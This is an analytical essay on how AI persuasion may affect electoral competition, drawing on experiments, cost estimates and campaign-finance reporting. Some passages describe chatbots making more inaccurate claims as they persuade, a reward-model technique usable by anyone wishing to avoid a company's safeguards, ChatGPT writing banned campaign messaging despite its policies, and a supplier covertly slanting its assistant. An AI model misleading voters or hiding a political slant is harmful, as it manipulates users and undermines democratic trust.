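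If cheap communication makes competition between candidates more equal, money should affect results less as campaigns become cheaper. Britain has required candidates to report their expenses since 1854, and *It Takes Money to Make MPs* (Cagé and Dewitte, 2025) uses those reports to track spending alongside votes across 160 years of general elections. The average candidate spent about 27 times a household's annual earnings in the 1860s and 1870s, but less than a fifth of one year's earnings in the most recent elections.

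The link between money and votes nevertheless became stronger. It was weakest in 1886 and almost ten times as strong at its peak in 1997, then fell sharply in 2001 to a level that was still high by historical standards. On average over the whole period, candidates received 1.1% more votes for each extra percentage point of their constituency's total spending that was theirs. Cagé and Dewitte estimate that this amounts to about 119 votes for €905. They measure each candidate's share of the spending, so outspending rivals can matter more even while everyone spends less.

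British campaign spending fell partly because campaigning became cheaper and partly because Parliament capped it from 1883. The caps can't explain the whole fall, because recent candidates have spent on average only about a third of the legal maximum.

Popular candidates attract both money and votes, so none of this proves that the money bought the votes. For example, Davis Vanguard reports that 20 candidates in the 2026 Texas and North Carolina primaries received funding connected to AI interests and that only one lost. The funding may have been very effective, or the donors may have picked likely winners. Conversely, candidates who are behind may spend more to catch up, which would make money look less effective than it is.

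Cagé and Dewitte partly address this problem by comparing the same candidate in different elections, which removes the influence of fixed traits such as charisma. This roughly halved their estimate, so much of the raw association came from those traits. The method can't remove the influence of things that change between elections, such as a scandal or a surge in popularity. The rise in the correlation over time is open to similar doubt, because it would also occur if donors became better at spotting winners, even if each pound bought no more votes than before.

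Cagé and Dewitte's evidence on media is stronger. The government paused licensing of commercial radio stations from 1976 to 1980, so at the 1979 election some constituencies had a new local station while similar ones were still waiting. An extra percentage point of spending share was associated with 0.3% more votes in constituencies without a station and 1.2% more in those with full coverage. Candidates could not legally buy advertisements on the air, but Cagé and Dewitte suggest that stations amplified their other campaigning by reporting on it. Between 2005 and 2010, broadband internet also strengthened the link between spending and votes. These comparisons are good evidence that new media strengthened the correlation, but they can't establish how many votes the spending caused, because it was not randomly assigned.

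The leveling view still holds for entering a race, though money continues to have a large effect on who wins. Cagé and Dewitte say that the internet made it easier to run, and the number of candidates per constituency peaked at an average of 6.2 in 2010. The British evidence also concerns wealth rather than incumbency, so a rich challenger could benefit as much as a rich incumbent. But it does count against the assumption that a cheaper or more open medium must make money less important.

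### Where the three views part

| Point of dispute | Entrenchment | Small effects | Leveling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and duration of effects | Large, and either lasting or cheap to renew before polling day | Small outside paid experiments, and hard to sustain | Large enough to matter, especially for candidates whom voters don't know |
| Access | The rich and powerful get the best systems first and stay ahead | Rivals adapt before a lead matters much | Falling prices give poor campaigns what only rich ones could afford |
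| Reach | Money, office or control of a platform brings an audience | Scarce attention limits every campaign | Cheap tools help unknown candidates find an audience |
| Votes gained | Enough to decide contests after the other side has replied | Few, because opposing campaigns largely cancel out | More for challengers than for incumbents |
| Feedback from office | Winners gain money, data and influence over who else has access | Too small an advantage to build on | Weak, because the next challenger can buy the same tools |

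If AI conversations reach few voters, or if their effects vanish before polling day, they will neither entrench incumbents nor help challengers much in ordinary elections, and it hardly matters who has the better system. If reach and effects are both substantial, access determines which side benefits. Whether that advantage stays marginal or becomes lock-in then depends mostly on whether winning office renews it, since otherwise it lasts only until a rival catches up.

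## How persuasive AI is and how long its effects last

The entrenchment, small-effects and leveling views differ first on how large AI's effects are and how long they last. In the largest comparison between AI and skilled humans, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with a total of 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four, committing to their main analyses before collecting data.

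### AI against debaters and canvassers

In the first three experiments, each conversation was about one of ten British policy proposals, which participants rated before and after. Software paired them at random with an AI or a human, and nobody told them which. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

The human persuaders included 132 ordinary survey workers, 87 others who had done best in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The third experiment included 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

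| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders, and in the first two experiments no individual human had a higher estimated effect than AI. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% switched to supporting it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans.

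Forty-three of the debaters received about eight hours of coaching to test whether people could learn to match AI. They studied their earlier conversations, saw how much each one had changed the other person's views, and read what the AI would have written at the same point. They improved by 1 point, too little to distinguish from chance. A campaign without AI probably can't close the gap by training its staff.

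The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also change what people do. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to an AI, and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. AI had a smaller lead over the canvassers, 6 percentage points, in the share of people who gave anything. That measure is closer to voting, because a person either votes for a candidate or doesn't.

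### Opinions on policy and votes for candidates

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 to 100 between the two leading candidates and also said how they would vote that day. The main results compare people who talked to one candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the other's, so each difference combines the effects of two chatbots persuading in opposite directions.

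| Election | Gap in preference (0–100 scale) | Gap in stated votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 | 3.1 for Harris, 2.2 for Trump |
| Canada | 10.0 | 8.4 for Carney, 9.8 for Poilievre |
| Poland, first round | 9.9 | 9.5 for Trzaskowski, 6.3 for Nawrocki |

In the American experiment, Kamala Harris's margin over Donald Trump was 5.3 points higher among people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot than among those who talked to the pro-Trump one. If both chatbots were equally effective, a campaign that had the only chatbot would improve its margin by about 2.6 points among voters who talked to the chatbot. The same calculation for Canada gives about 9 points.

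Other accounts of these experiments give figures that are easy to misread. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, but those are points on the preference scale, not a share of votes. Lin, in *Governing AI Persuasion*, writes that one in 11 Canadians who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot switched their vote to Mark Carney. Carney's share among everyone who talked to it rose by only 5 points, so the one-in-11 figure probably leaves out people who already supported him and couldn't switch.

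The chatbots could also mobilize supporters. In the United States, people who talked to a chatbot arguing for the candidate they already preferred said they were 2 to 3 points more likely to vote. Canadian supporters showed no clear gain overall.

Lin and colleagues found much larger effects on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views on it, those who heard the case for the measure ended up 22.7 points more favorable than those who heard the case against, almost eight times the gap in preference for American presidential candidates. The comparison is uneven because the presidential figure includes committed partisans, but even strong opponents of the measure became 14.8 points more favorable than a control group. Opinions on an unfamiliar policy seem far easier to change than loyalty to a party or a famous candidate, so the policy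 results of Hackenburg and colleagues are a poor guide to presidential votes. They may be a better guide to referendums and contests without party labels.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

A campaign without a chatbot could still advertise, so it is useful to compare chatbots with advertisements. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues showed some participants a 30-to-60-second video that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. Others discussed the proposal with one of four chatbots. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. When the chatbots argued against a $15 minimum wage, they raised opposition by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement. The second comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the advertisement blank, so Chen and colleagues adapted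 a figure from an earlier study. That study used an older model and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, which suggests that newer models have become more persuasive.

Lin puts the usual effect of television and digital advertising at 0.5 to 2 points of voter preference, so a campaign should not expect a video to win over 13.5% of its viewers. Chen and colleagues asked about policies instead of candidates, and did so immediately afterwards. The ratio of the chatbot's effect to the advertisement's is more useful than either number alone. It is about 1.5 for tuition and 2.3 for the minimum wage. Even this ratio overstates the chatbots' advantage, since a conversation takes much more of a voter's time than a short video.

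In November 2025, Chen and colleagues had newer models argue against participants' existing views. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 16.7% of participants, GPT-5 14.5%, Gemini 3 13.6% and Grok 4 10.7%. A campaign limited to Grok 4 would have had less than two-thirds the effect of a rival using Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Speed, length and the number of claims

In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, AI wrote replies averaging 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. To test whether this explained AI's lead, the researchers limited some of the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The restricted AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of zero, give or take about 1.7 points.

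The restriction also reduced the number of fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Once the analysis adjusted for the number of claims, human and AI persuaders did not clearly differ in persuasiveness.

This explanation comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British participants. The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. An instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more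 persuasion.

Lin and colleagues tested the idea by telling some chatbots not to use facts. The gap in candidate preference fell from 10.0 to about 4 points in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2 points in Poland.

Chen and colleagues used the same information instruction as the *Levers* study but found no overall advantage. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. When another model rated the conversations, heavier use of sources and numbers was unrelated to persuasion, while urging people to take concrete action was strongly related to it. They also point out that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse in other ways, so the Canadian and Polish results may overstate the importance of facts.

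The restriction on speed and length has a similar problem, because it changed several things at once. The number of claims therefore predicts persuasion well in most of these experiments, but it is less certain that the claims themselves persuade people. Adding more and more claims also wouldn't bring steady gains. The 25 extra claims that unrestricted AI made were associated with about 4 points of extra persuasion, or less than 0.2 points each.

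Campaigns' text messages to voters are usually short, and AI that keeps its replies short may lose its lead over the best humans. It would still persuade about as well as a coached champion debater, and a campaign could run thousands of such conversations at once. The campaign's advantage over a rival without AI would then come mainly from the number of voters it could reach rather than from better arguments.

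### The cost in accuracy

Persuasive models also tend to be less accurate. In the *Levers of Political Persuasion* experiments, 81% of all claims were rated accurate when fact-checked. For a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, accuracy was 62% when it was told to rely on information and 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average combination.

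Falsehoods did not seem to cause the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims. A campaign that limited its chatbot to approved material would therefore probably be somewhat less persuasive than a less careful rival, although neither would gain much by lying on purpose.

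Voters can't be relied on to punish the side that is less careful about accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how much participants felt the persuader had made things up. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders, so a model can be persuasive without being unreliable.

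Models may make more errors when arguing for some political parties than for others. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied. Two campaigns with the same subscription could therefore get chatbots that differ in accuracy, even if the supplier didn't intend to favor either campaign.

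### From one month to ten

All these effects were measured minutes after a conversation. When the *Levers* study contacted participants again a month later, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect on policy opinions remained.

The evidence is less clear for candidates. When Lin and colleagues contacted their American participants again after more than a month, about a third of each person's initial movement on the preference scale remained. But when they compared the two groups directly, the gap was about a quarter of its original size and too small to distinguish from zero. The gap in stated votes for Harris was still 3 points, while the gap in stated votes for Trump had vanished.

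The longest test comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who contacted their participants again in September 2026. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people rated the same proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the conversations the researchers could follow up, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (uncertainty range 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, leaving AI 1.5 points ahead.

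The donation effect did not last either. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, participants received another £1 and chose again how much to give. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on that decision.

The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and many participants did not return. But AI's lead remained when the researchers adjusted for who had dropped out. The lasting effect also suggests that participants in the original experiments were not merely saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, since they would have had little reason to keep doing so months later.

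The follow-ups suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If the effect shrank by 60% every month, about 1% would remain after five months and almost nothing after ten, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% remained. The studies used different models and issues, so this is only a rough picture.

The fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 matters more to the entrenchment argument than the 1.9 points that remained. An incumbent who used AI to persuade voters early in a term would have lost most of the benefit by the next election. Decay is a much smaller problem for a campaign that talks to voters in the last few days before they vote.

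### From paid conversations to elections

Voters may not talk to an AI for 14 minutes unless they are paid, but payment alone doesn't explain why participants talked for so long. Participants in *Levers* could have left after two exchanges and kept their fee, yet they stayed for nine minutes on average. This suggests that people don't find such conversations tedious once they have begun. But these participants had already signed up for a study, unlike a voter who gets an unexpected text message.

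Some conditions may have exaggerated AI's lead over humans. Hackenburg and colleagues did not let anyone paste text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker could paste in a prepared answer full of facts. The persuaders and participants were also strangers, and a volunteer who texts friends and neighbors may do better than a hired debater. That would help a challenger with local supporters but little money.

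Telling people they are talking to an AI might not make it much less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and participants in the candidate experiments knew that an AI would try to persuade them. AI may now be more persuasive than it was in those experiments, which Lin and colleagues ran in 2024 and 2025 with models that are now old.

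A campaign's advantage also depends on how effective its rival's chatbot is. On the American figures, a campaign with the only chatbot would gain about 2.6 points of margin among the voters it talked to. If the rival had a chatbot 64% as effective, which is how Grok 4 compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the minimum wage, and both talked to the same voters, the advantage would shrink to about 0.9 points. On the Canadian figures, it would shrink from 9 points to a little over 3. If those conversations took place a month before the vote and a third of the effect survived, the advantage would be about 0.3 points on the American figures and 1 point on the Canadian ones. It would be smaller still across the whole electorate.

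A campaign could try to offset decay by talking to the same voters repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues say that future research should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a conversation raises a candidate's share by 3 points among those who have it, that 40% of this remains after one month, and that 15% remains from the second month on. A campaign talks to the same people once a month for six months, the last time just before the election. If the effects add up, the total is

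3 × (1 + 0.4 + 4 × 0.15) = 6 points,

twice the effect of the last conversation alone. If each new conversation only restores what the voter has forgotten, the total is 3 points and the five earlier conversations were wasted. The total could be lower still if voters tire of the messages and stop replying.

A campaign has to get people to reply each time it contacts them, but people return to a general-purpose assistant on their own because it is useful. If repeated contact does sustain persuasion, it would therefore favor the companies that run such assistants, and governments that can influence them, more than a candidate who has bought a better texting service.

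## Who can use persuasive AI and who controls it

A lead in persuasive AI is worth little if a rival can get an equally good system before the election. How soon a rival can catch up depends on what makes a system persuasive, since only a few companies can afford to train a larger model but anyone can write better instructions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* measured such factors separately and found that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%.

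| Change to the system | Gain in persuasive effect (points) | Who can make the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 | A few large developers |
| OpenAI's update of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.5 | OpenAI |
| Choosing the best of many replies, open models | 2.3 | Anyone with records of enough past conversations |
| Choosing the best of many replies, proprietary models | 0.6 | The same, if the supplier allows it |
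| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | Anyone with access to a model |
| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.4 | Anyone with data on voters |

### How a small model caught up with a large one

The largest gain in the table came from OpenAI's own work on GPT-4o. The two versions were about the same size, and outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed between them. The added persuasiveness may have been a side effect of training for something else.

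The researchers' own method used a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. They trained it on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far each participant's opinion had moved. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one that the reward model predicted would change the participant's mind most. A simpler method, training models to imitate the most successful conversations, brought no clear gain.

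With the reward model, the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of this size can run on a laptop, so a campaign with little money could in principle use the same method, as could anyone who wanted to avoid a large company's safeguards.

The small model was still less persuasive than the best systems, such as the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which had an effect of almost 12 points. The reward model was also a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service, so in 2025 a campaign that OpenAI had cut off would have needed another capable model to judge the replies. That is much less of an obstacle now, because anyone can download models far stronger than GPT-4o.

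### How long a lead lasts

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Once a campaign has a copy of the model, the developer can't take it back or monitor how the campaign uses it.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far the best open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones by counting the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American one. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of model ability, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

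These indexes measure general ability, and persuasiveness doesn't follow it closely. Grok 3 was probably a much larger model than GPT-4o, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive. The lag in persuasion could therefore be shorter or longer than three months. A campaign's choice of proprietary model may also matter more than having the newest one. On the minimum wage, the share of participants who shifted was 6 percentage points higher with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than with Grok 4.

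AI prices are also falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost falls by 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches that score, slowing to 32% a quarter two years later. Buyers therefore pay the largest premium for a new ability at the start, and that premium soon shrinks. Estimates vary with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only about threefold on another. Even a threefold fall would matter to a campaign, and at Roodman and Bye's rate, a campaign could generate 12 candidate replies for roughly what one cost a year earlier.

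Campaigns already spend very little on the models themselves. The Washington Post found in campaign finance disclosures that 39 congressional candidates, along with about 30 political action committees and parties, reported paying for an OpenAI subscription. The largest political spender was the Republican National Committee, at roughly $9,700, according to Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026), which quotes the Post at length. Consultants told the Post that the disclosures understate how many candidates use such tools, and payments to vendors who resell AI wouldn't show up as payments to OpenAI. Still, most serious congressional campaigns could afford $9,700. By comparison, Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that campaigns spent $137 million on AI-made advertisements in the same election cycle.

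### What money can't buy overnight

Records of persuasive conversations are harder to get than models. A reward model has to learn which replies changed people's minds, and transcripts alone aren't enough for that, so a campaign would need to ask people for their opinion before and after each conversation.

Only some actors could afford the cost. Conversations in the *Levers* experiments lasted nine minutes on average, so 56,283 of them would take about 8,400 hours of participants' time. At an assumed £10 an hour, that comes to £84,000 before staff and software. A national party could easily pay that, but a candidate for a state legislature could not. A vendor could spread the cost over hundreds of clients, but this would help local candidates from a major party more than independents or new parties that no vendor wants to serve.

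Such a collection could also stay useful from one election to the next. The reward model was trained on conversations with GPT-4o but still improved Llama, so a campaign could switch models without collecting its data again. This result is the strongest argument for a lasting data advantage.

But the advantage was small for anyone who already had a leading model. Choosing among replies added only 0.6 points to the proprietary models, perhaps because their candidate replies resembled one another. *Levers* suggests that a better procedure could add more, since the one it tested chose only among replies written under the same instructions. A party's files on individual voters help it find people, but giving the model that information added less than half a point, even less than choosing among replies did.

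Test audiences, like conversation records, are scarce because real people have to give up their time. Simulated voters might become a cheap substitute if they react as real ones do. Skilled staff are becoming easier to find. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants that the Post cites, 57% of consultants used AI every day, up from 34% a year earlier, although mainly for internal work. The left's reluctance to use AI may not last either. Katie Harbath, a former Meta executive who now runs a consulting firm, told the Post that people on the left had begun to ask why they weren't using AI if the right was.

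### Campaign rules that companies enforce unevenly

A campaign that can afford a model may still not be allowed to use it. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits political campaigning, which it defines as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" that directly or implicitly advocates for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* notes that OpenAI's formal policy bans any use for campaigning, while its election statement seems to allow campaigns other uses. Anthropic has a similar range of election rules.

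Campaigns do much of what OpenAI forbids. Two candidates said in official filings that they had used their OpenAI subscriptions for advertising. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told the Post that most people use AI to write emails, advertisements and scripts but nobody will say so. He finds the rules arbitrary because a campaign may use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early-childhood education but not to write a social media post promoting it.

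The Post's tests, as quoted by Slashdot, show that enforcement is unpredictable. In late July and early August, ChatGPT wrote fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran running for office. About a month later, it refused the same request. It also wrote an email soliciting donations for a particular candidate, then refused to do so later that day. The problem dates back to at least 2023. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* describes tests from that year in which ChatGPT readily wrote messages urging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump and young city-dwellers to vote for Biden.

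A ban would reduce inequality between campaigns if everyone followed it. If only scrupulous campaigns comply, the ban favors candidates who ignore it, can hand the work to an outside group, or have staff who can run an open-weight model. These advantages aren't exclusive to incumbents, although an experienced incumbent is more likely to have such staff and allies.

Erratic enforcement also makes bias harder to notice. The refusals the Post recorded seem to have depended on the task and the day, not on the candidate's politics. But if a company did refuse one party more often, a campaign that met a few refusals couldn't tell whether they were due to bias or chance. Suppose a model grants 60% of one party's requests and 50% of the other's. An outsider would need to send about 400 matched requests for each party to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A watchdog could easily automate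 this test and catch bias that a candidate might miss.

Weaker arguments are much harder to catch, because the only sure test is whether people find them less persuasive. If a model were 2 points less persuasive for one side, and participants' opinion changes had a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented but plausible figure), the same test would take nearly 1,600 conversations for each side. Testers would have to repeat it for other issues and after every update.

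### Control of the assistants people already use

Supplier control matters more when the supplier also has the audience, as a company with a popular assistant does.

OpenAI currently doesn't let campaigns pay to reach that audience. Its *Ad policies* (2026), updated on November 20, prohibit ads for or against candidates, parties and public policies. They also bar government bodies from advertising, even for public services, and keep ads out of conversations about political advocacy. These rules deny an incumbent government advertising that it would otherwise be well placed to buy.

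OpenAI sets these rules, though, and notes that its list of permitted categories may change. It is already testing a product that a campaign would want. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents, which let someone who clicks on an advertisement in ChatGPT chat with the advertiser's own AI agent. If OpenAI admitted political advertisers, a candidate's agent could chat with voters inside an application they already use. Selling that access would favor candidates with money even if OpenAI offered it to everyone, and offering it to only one side would be a far more direct use of supplier control than anything in the current rules.

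Candidates can still try to influence what an assistant tells voters about them by publishing material for it to find when it searches the web. An incumbent with years of press coverage has a head start. If little has been written about a challenger, she may have more control, since her own website could supply most of the answer, but a well-funded opponent could publish attacks for the assistant to find too.

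The company could also build a slant into the assistant itself. The candidate experiments, in which a chatbot argued openly for one side, give a rough idea of how much this could achieve. In the American experiment, having the only chatbot gave a side about 2.6 points of margin among the people who talked to it. An assistant subtle enough to pass as neutral would make a weaker case in any one conversation. If it had a quarter of the effect, it would move the margin among its users by about 0.65 points.

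The effect could be larger than that, because users wouldn't resist a slant they didn't suspect. But if journalists or a former employee revealed the slant, users would trust the assistant's answers on politics less, and some would stop using it.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their owners also have the political power of any rich industry. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in contributions before the midterms from AI developers, executives and investors, including Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The money went to industry-affiliated super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and to "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. The Center sees the cryptocurrency industry's recent election spending as the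 model for these contributions.

The Center lists OpenAI among the donors, but OpenAI denies in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it has given to any super PAC, candidate or campaign. Both accounts could be accurate if the money came from OpenAI's executives or went to other kinds of groups. The distinction matters less for the balance of political power than for the company's reputation, since an executive who became rich from AI has much the same interest as the company in how Congress regulates it.

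*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) describes donors putting tens of millions of dollars into both supporting and opposing AI, a split that partly reflects disputes within the industry. By late October, the industry's super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

Donors could do this spending even if they had never built a chatbot. They pay the same prices for advertisements as other groups, opponents can spend money in response, and the public can see much of the spending. Quietly adjusting a model costs a company almost nothing and does not appear in a campaign finance report. Political spending and control over a model could still reinforce each other. For example, a company that helped elect friendly legislators might use them to block a law requiring audits of its models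 for political bias.

### Which inequality is likely to last

Unequal access to capable models looks temporary. Open-weight models follow the best proprietary ones within months, the price of a given ability falls quickly, and the instruction that worked best in the *Levers* experiments can be written in one sentence. A House member who has better AI in one election may not have the same advantage two years later.

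The most serious difficulty for this view is that elections have fixed dates. If only one side can use a model from September, an open equivalent released in December comes too late for a November vote. The lead can also recur. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) observes that the gap between open and closed models resets with every release cycle, so a side that always bought the newest system could stay a few months ahead indefinitely. But a few months' lead would probably win few votes. If the *Levers* estimate still holds, the lead would have to equal a tenfold difference in training compute to add even 1.6 points to the effect of a conversation, before any of that effect faded.

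Law could affect rivals' access to persuasive AI more than technology does. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models during the summer of 2026 and decided against one. If a government outlawed these models and influenced which campaigns the remaining suppliers served, rivals could no longer catch up by waiting. American campaigns could also face a lag longer than 93 days, because the best open-weight model is Chinese. A candidate who thought it too embarrassing or risky to use would have to rely on the best American one, which is further behind.

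Control of widely used assistants looks more durable. Falling prices don't weaken it, and a company's private models may be better than anything its customers or rivals can get. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the scores in the comparison earlier, with models they hadn't released.

Competition among suppliers is the best reason to doubt that one company could decide which arguments campaigns can generate. A campaign that one company refuses can go to another or download a model. Many businesses are already switching to cheaper models to cut costs. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says these models can do many routine tasks for as little as one-fiftieth of the cost.

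Competition protects voters less than it protects campaigns. A campaign that downloads Kimi gets a persuasive model, but it doesn't get ChatGPT's users. Those users chose their assistant because it is useful or familiar, and they won't leave over a slant they haven't noticed. Rival assistants would offset one another only if their slants differed and each had a large enough audience. AI companies disagree about regulation, so they are less likely to share a slant on that subject than their shared wealth might suggest. Competition would protect voters least on a measure that threatened all the large suppliers, such as a tax on computing power, because users who switched assistants might get much the same answer.

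## How many voters AI conversations reach and at what cost

A campaign that downloads a capable model still has to find voters who will talk to it. Suppose a district has 300,000 voters and 1% of them reply to the campaign's chatbot. If the conversation raises the candidate's share among them by 5 points, the campaign gains 150 votes. An advertisement that 80% of the district sees would gain 240 votes by raising the candidate's share among those viewers by 0.1 points. Making the chatbot twice as persuasive would increase its gain to 300 votes, while getting 5% of voters to reply would increase it to 750. Hackenburg and colleagues note that digital content in general varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is.

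### The price of a persuaded voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of both of Zaller's steps, receiving a message and accepting it. In its experiments, two versions of Claude were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates. In one, the chatbot and the video each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 points immediately and about 5 points a month later. The paper bases all its cost estimates on the 5-point effect.

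Participants had to watch the video, whereas voters can look away from an advertisement. The researchers therefore asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would survive in a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest, because campaign effects are often minimal and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. That leaves an effect of 0.05 points, or one persuaded viewer in 2,000. Practitioners put the price of such advertisements at $50 per 1,000 views in the 2024 election, or 5 cents each, so the cost per persuaded voter is

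$0.05 / 0.0005 = $100.

For the chatbot, the researchers tried to recruit people themselves. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat, and 55 people wrote at least one message. Each conversation cost $3.68, including 5 cents for running the model. At 0.05 persuaded voters per conversation, that comes to $74 per persuaded voter. Conversations cost less when the researchers offered people $1 to chat, and least on Prolific, a site where people take paid surveys.

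| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter | Projected votes at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 | 21,000 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 | No projection |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 | 57,000 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 | 5,500 |

The chatbot looks cheaper largely because the calculation discounts the advertisement's effect by 99% and doesn't discount the chatbot's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and their transcripts suggest that Prolific users are more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who arrive through Meta. The advertisement would match the cheapest chatbot if 2% of its effect survived, and would cost about $7 per persuaded voter if 14% survived, as the median expert estimated. The estimates therefore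 don't establish that chatbots were the cheaper method, even in 2025. They also count people who changed their minds about a policy, and votes for well-known candidates are harder to change.

Chen and colleagues thought chatbots would be hard to use at scale because people have to choose to talk to them. Prolific has only about 110,000 active American users. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the offer of $1, and 73 of them, less than 1%, wrote at least two messages. The projection of 57,000 votes assumes that half of all American adults would see the same offer and respond at the same rate. That projection may be too high, because people tend to respond better to a university than to other organizations. The YouTube projection is smaller, but it uses an audience of 42 million that an advertiser can readily buy within a month.

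### What has changed since 2025

Chatbots have become more persuasive. In 2026, Chen and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, reported that newer models had about 1.5 times the effect of an advertisement on the tuition question. If the lasting effect grew in the same proportion, from 5 points to 7.5, the cost per persuaded voter would fall to between $32 and $49.

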